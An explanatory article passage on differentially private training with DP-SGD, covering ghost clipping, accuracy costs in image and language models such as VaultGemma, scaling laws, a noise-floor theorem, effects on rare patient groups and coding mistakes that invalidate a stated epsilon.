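McKenna and colleagues mapped these trade-offs using only a privacy accountant, without training any models. Repeatedly doubling epsilon, the amount of data or the batch size reduces the noise by less each time if the other two stay the same, but raising all three together keeps reducing it. A hospital with 10,000 patients can't add more data, so buying more computers to run larger batches will soon stop helping.

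### A separate gradient for every record

Clipping requires the length of each record's gradient, and the obvious way to get it is to store every record's gradient separately. For a network with 71,000 weights and a batch of 600 records, that means storing about 43 million numbers instead of 71,000. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues had no efficient way to compute per-record gradients for convolutional layers, which is one reason they took those layers from a network trained on public images.

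*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (El Mais, Chehab and colleagues, 2026) describes ghost clipping, a method that uses less memory. In a simple layer, each entry of a record's gradient is one input multiplied by one error signal, so the gradient's length is the length of the input vector times the length of the error vector. For the digit network's first layer, the computer needs only 1,060 numbers per record to find this length, instead of 60,000. It then multiplies each record's loss by its clipping factor and computes the batch's gradient in a second pass.

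Ghost clipping runs into trouble with many language models, which use the same table of weights to read words and to predict them. The gradient of that table has two parts, g₁ and g₂, and its squared length is

‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + 2⟨g₁, g₂⟩

The usual shortcut leaves out the last term. If the two parts point the same way, the true gradient can be up to √2 times as long as the software calculates, so one record's contribution can exceed the clipping limit and the stated epsilon is wrong. El Mais and colleagues know of no way to compute the missing term without building the gradients. They instead gave two small language models separate tables, which cut memory use by over 60% and raised accuracy on three classification tasks by up to 4.74 percentage points.

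### Accuracy on images

Abadi and colleagues reported these results in 2016, all with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Private accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.5 | 90% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 2 | 95% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 8 | 97% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 2 | 67% | about 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 70% | about 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 73% | about 80% |

On the digits, training with privacy at epsilon 2 roughly tripled the error rate, from 1.7% to 5%. The photographs were harder, even though the network's convolutional layers had already been trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection that Abadi and colleagues treated as public. Only the later layers were trained on private data. The same network reached about 86% accuracy when all its layers were trained without privacy.

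Ten years later, private networks trained without public photographs still lose a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best result that Zhu and colleagues cite at epsilon 1 is 25 percentage points below their own non-private model. On CIFAR-100, private training reached 43.33% at epsilon 3, compared with 84.02% without privacy. Pretraining on public photographs closes most of the gap on CIFAR-10, so the hospital should start from a public network if it can find one that suits its scans. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds even though everyone would know the starting weights.

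### Accuracy in language models

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, entirely with DP-SGD, at epsilon 2 and a delta of about 10⁻¹⁰. At its release, it was the largest language model with public weights trained this way from the start.

Its noise multiplier was 0.614 and each step used about 518,000 stretches of text, so the noise vector in the average gradient was only about 4% as long as the clipping limit. The figure for the digit network, which has 14,000 times fewer weights, was 178%. Training took 2,048 specialised chips and 100,000 steps.

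The table compares VaultGemma with a recent ordinary model of the same size and with a larger one from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing what comes next) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. They gave VaultGemma, their privately trained model, 50-token openings from about a million training samples and found no case in which it reproduced the text that followed, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model did so at a measurable rate.

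VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, not a person or a document. The training data can include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. Under the simple rule for groups, which multiplies epsilon by the number of records, a short document in seven sequences has a guarantee of only epsilon 14.

The model was also less accurate about facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles didn't exist when it was trained and VaultGemma's training data probably included them.

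### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. To find one for private training, McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights to fill in missing words, at 18 noise levels. They trained every model with batches of 1,024 and used privacy accounting to calculate which larger batches and epsilons would produce the same noise. This saves much computation but may understate the benefit of large batches.

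One study found that private models should usually be at least ten times smaller than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, and the best ordinary one about 10 billion. Ordinary models do best with about 20 tokens of training text per weight, while private ones with epsilon between 1 and 10 typically need 1,000 to 100,000. Less suitable choices of model size, batch size and number of steps needed 5 to 100 times as much computation as good ones.

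More computation also stops helping at some point. With text from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, models hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, which was enough to train a model with 114 million weights. For a model with a billion weights, McKenna and colleagues suggest text from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Sinha and colleagues planned VaultGemma with a modified version of these scaling laws, and the model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

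Even at epsilon 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best balance between training text and model weights looked more like the balance at epsilon 1 than the one in ordinary training.

### The noise floor

In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) proved a limit on how low the noise multiplier can go while privacy stays strong. Their theorem covers a single pass over shuffled data in M batches, so each record is in exactly one batch. It assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update and knows everyone else's clipped gradients, and that Jane's gradient has the full length C.

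After subtracting the other patients' gradients, the attacker has one number for each batch, measured along Jane's gradient in units of the noise's standard deviation. These M numbers are pure noise, except that one is larger by 1/σ if her record was used. The largest of M noise values is usually a little below √(2 ln M), so if 1/σ exceeds that, her batch tends to stand out.

The attacker can simply guess that Jane is in the data if any number exceeds 1/σ. If her record is there, this works at least half the time. If it isn't, and σ is at most

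1/√(2 ln M)

the attacker raises a false alarm with a probability of at most 1/√(4π ln M). For the hospital's 100 batches per pass, the floor is σ = 0.33 and the false alarm rate is at most 13%. The floor falls very slowly as M grows. It is 0.24 for a pass over the 1.3 million images of ImageNet in batches of 256, and 0.17 for 5.8 billion images. Random sampling has the same floor, but the attacker's guaranteed advantage is about a third smaller, because Jane's record may miss every batch.

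Ertan and van Dijk then trained networks with noise exactly at the floor. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and 25 passes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. With batches of 512, it fell only from 79.5% to 61.9%. They used a learning rate chosen for training without noise, so accuracy might have fallen less with better settings.

The theorem sets a minimum for the noise multiplier, but accuracy depends more on the multiplier divided by the batch size. That is why the batches of 512 did better despite a slightly higher multiplier. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that strong privacy and high utility can't go together, although Zhu and colleagues cite this work as showing that. VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.614 is nearly three times its minimum of about 0.22, yet its huge batches still kept the noise small.

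The floor is also far below any setting the hospital would consider. At the floor, epsilon in the CIFAR-10 experiment was at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. The hospital's planned σ of 4 is twelve times its own floor. Ertan and van Dijk write that private learning remains feasible, and they attribute the limit to the strong attacker that the definition of differential privacy assumes. Their theorem covers only one pass, and they leave longer training as an open problem.

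### Who loses the most accuracy

In the hospital's plan, the noise in any one direction adds up to about 283 times the clipping limit, while one patient can contribute at most about 50 times the limit. Five patients with the same rare disease can therefore contribute at most about 250 times the limit, which is less than the noise. A hundred such patients can contribute up to about 5,000 times the limit, which is enough for the network to learn from them.

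Part of this loss is unavoidable, because if the weights can hardly depend on one patient, they can't depend much on five either. Clipping makes it worse for small groups. Once a network fits the common cases, their gradients become short, but unusual patients, like the ten long-stay patients in the earlier example, still have long gradients, which clipping shortens.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. A network that classified faces by gender was already less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap.

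Later results are more mixed. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada et al., 2023) started from networks trained on public images and found that private medical classifiers showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than ordinary ones. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen et al., 2024) found that private training widened gaps under the usual objective but narrowed them when training aimed to improve the worst-off group. The hospital should therefore measure accuracy separately for each patient group it cares about, since average accuracy can be high even when the network fails on a rare disease.

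Ramesh and colleagues tested rarity directly by teaching GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes. At epsilon 13 or below it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times per pass. (A larger dataset would allow less noise at the same epsilon, so this isn't a general threshold.)

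A model that hasn't learned a fact may also invent one. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on articles about recent AI products. The source articles supported 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.6% after private fine-tuning at epsilon 8 and 32.9% with no fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning seems to have taught the model almost nothing about those products, though it didn't noticeably damage what it already knew.

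### Mistakes that make the stated epsilon false

A privacy accountant can't check that the code matches the settings entered into it. A network trained with faulty code looks the same as a correctly trained one and is often more accurate. Audits can expose some faults, but the hospital can find most by reading the code.

The most common mistake is to shuffle the data while using an accountant that assumes random sampling, as Abadi and colleagues did. Ertan and van Dijk write that most implementations still do this. If every one of the hospital's batches has exactly 100 patients and every patient appears once per pass, the code is shuffling. With random sampling, batch sizes would vary, usually between about 80 and 120 patients, and some patients would miss a whole pass. Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling at random, then bringing every batch to a fixed size by filling small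 ones with blanks and trimming large ones. The blanks took up less than 2% of each batch, and their accountant allowed for the trimming.

Dividing the noisy sum by the wrong number is harder to notice. Dividing the sum also divides the noise, so an attacker who measures the noise can work out the divisor. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual proofs don't account for this leak and that it grows with the number of weights.

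Suppose the hospital's network has a million weights. The gradients of 10,000 patients span at most 10,000 directions, so an attacker who knows the records can find 990,000 directions that contain only noise. From a single step, the attacker can measure the size of that noise to within about 0.07%. If the code divides by the actual batch size, the attacker can then work out exactly how many patients were in each batch, because the noise for a batch of 100 differs in size by about 1% from the noise for a batch of 101.

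The expected batch size can also leak if the code calculates it from the true number of records. Removing Jane's record changes it from 100 to 99.99. The attacker can't see that difference in one step, but over 5,000 steps the measurement error shrinks to about 0.001%, which is small enough to tell the two sizes apart. Rounding the expected size down usually hides the change, but with exactly 10,000 patients, removing Jane's record changes the rounded size from 100 to 99, which the attacker can see at once.

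Wang and colleagues found all three rules in successive versions of Opacus, Meta's private training library. Version 0.13 divided by the actual batch size, versions 0.14 to 1.4 by the expected size, and version 1.5 by the expected size rounded down. They also attacked the code of four published methods on small datasets and measured more leakage than the stated guarantees allow. The remedy is to write the number 100 into the code as a constant. If neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, both have the same number of records, so dividing by the expected size is also safe.

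Batch normalisation also breaks the proof. This common type of layer rescales each record's values using the average and spread of the whole batch, so Jane's record affects the gradients of all the other patients in her batch. Clipping limits the length of each gradient, but her record could still change each of the others by up to 2C. With 99 other patients, the sum could change by as much as 199C instead of C. The layer also stores running averages of the data, which the hospital would publish without noise. To check whether a network mixes records, the hospital can compute one patient's gradient alone and again as part of a batch, and see if the two differ. Layers that normalise each record separately don't have this problem.

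The last mistake is to report the epsilon of only the published run, which can't be detected from the final program. Suppose the hospital tries 20 combinations of learning rate and clipping limit on its patients' data, publishes the most accurate network and reports that run's epsilon, 0.75. This figure is too low because the choice depended on all 20 runs. Adding their epsilons gives 15, and putting all 100,000 steps through one accountant gives nearly 4. Abadi and colleagues point out that better rules exist for publishing only the best run. The hospital can also choose its settings on public data, which doesn't reduce its patients' privacy. To judge another group's private network, a reader needs to know how many runs came before it and whether the stated epsilon includes them.
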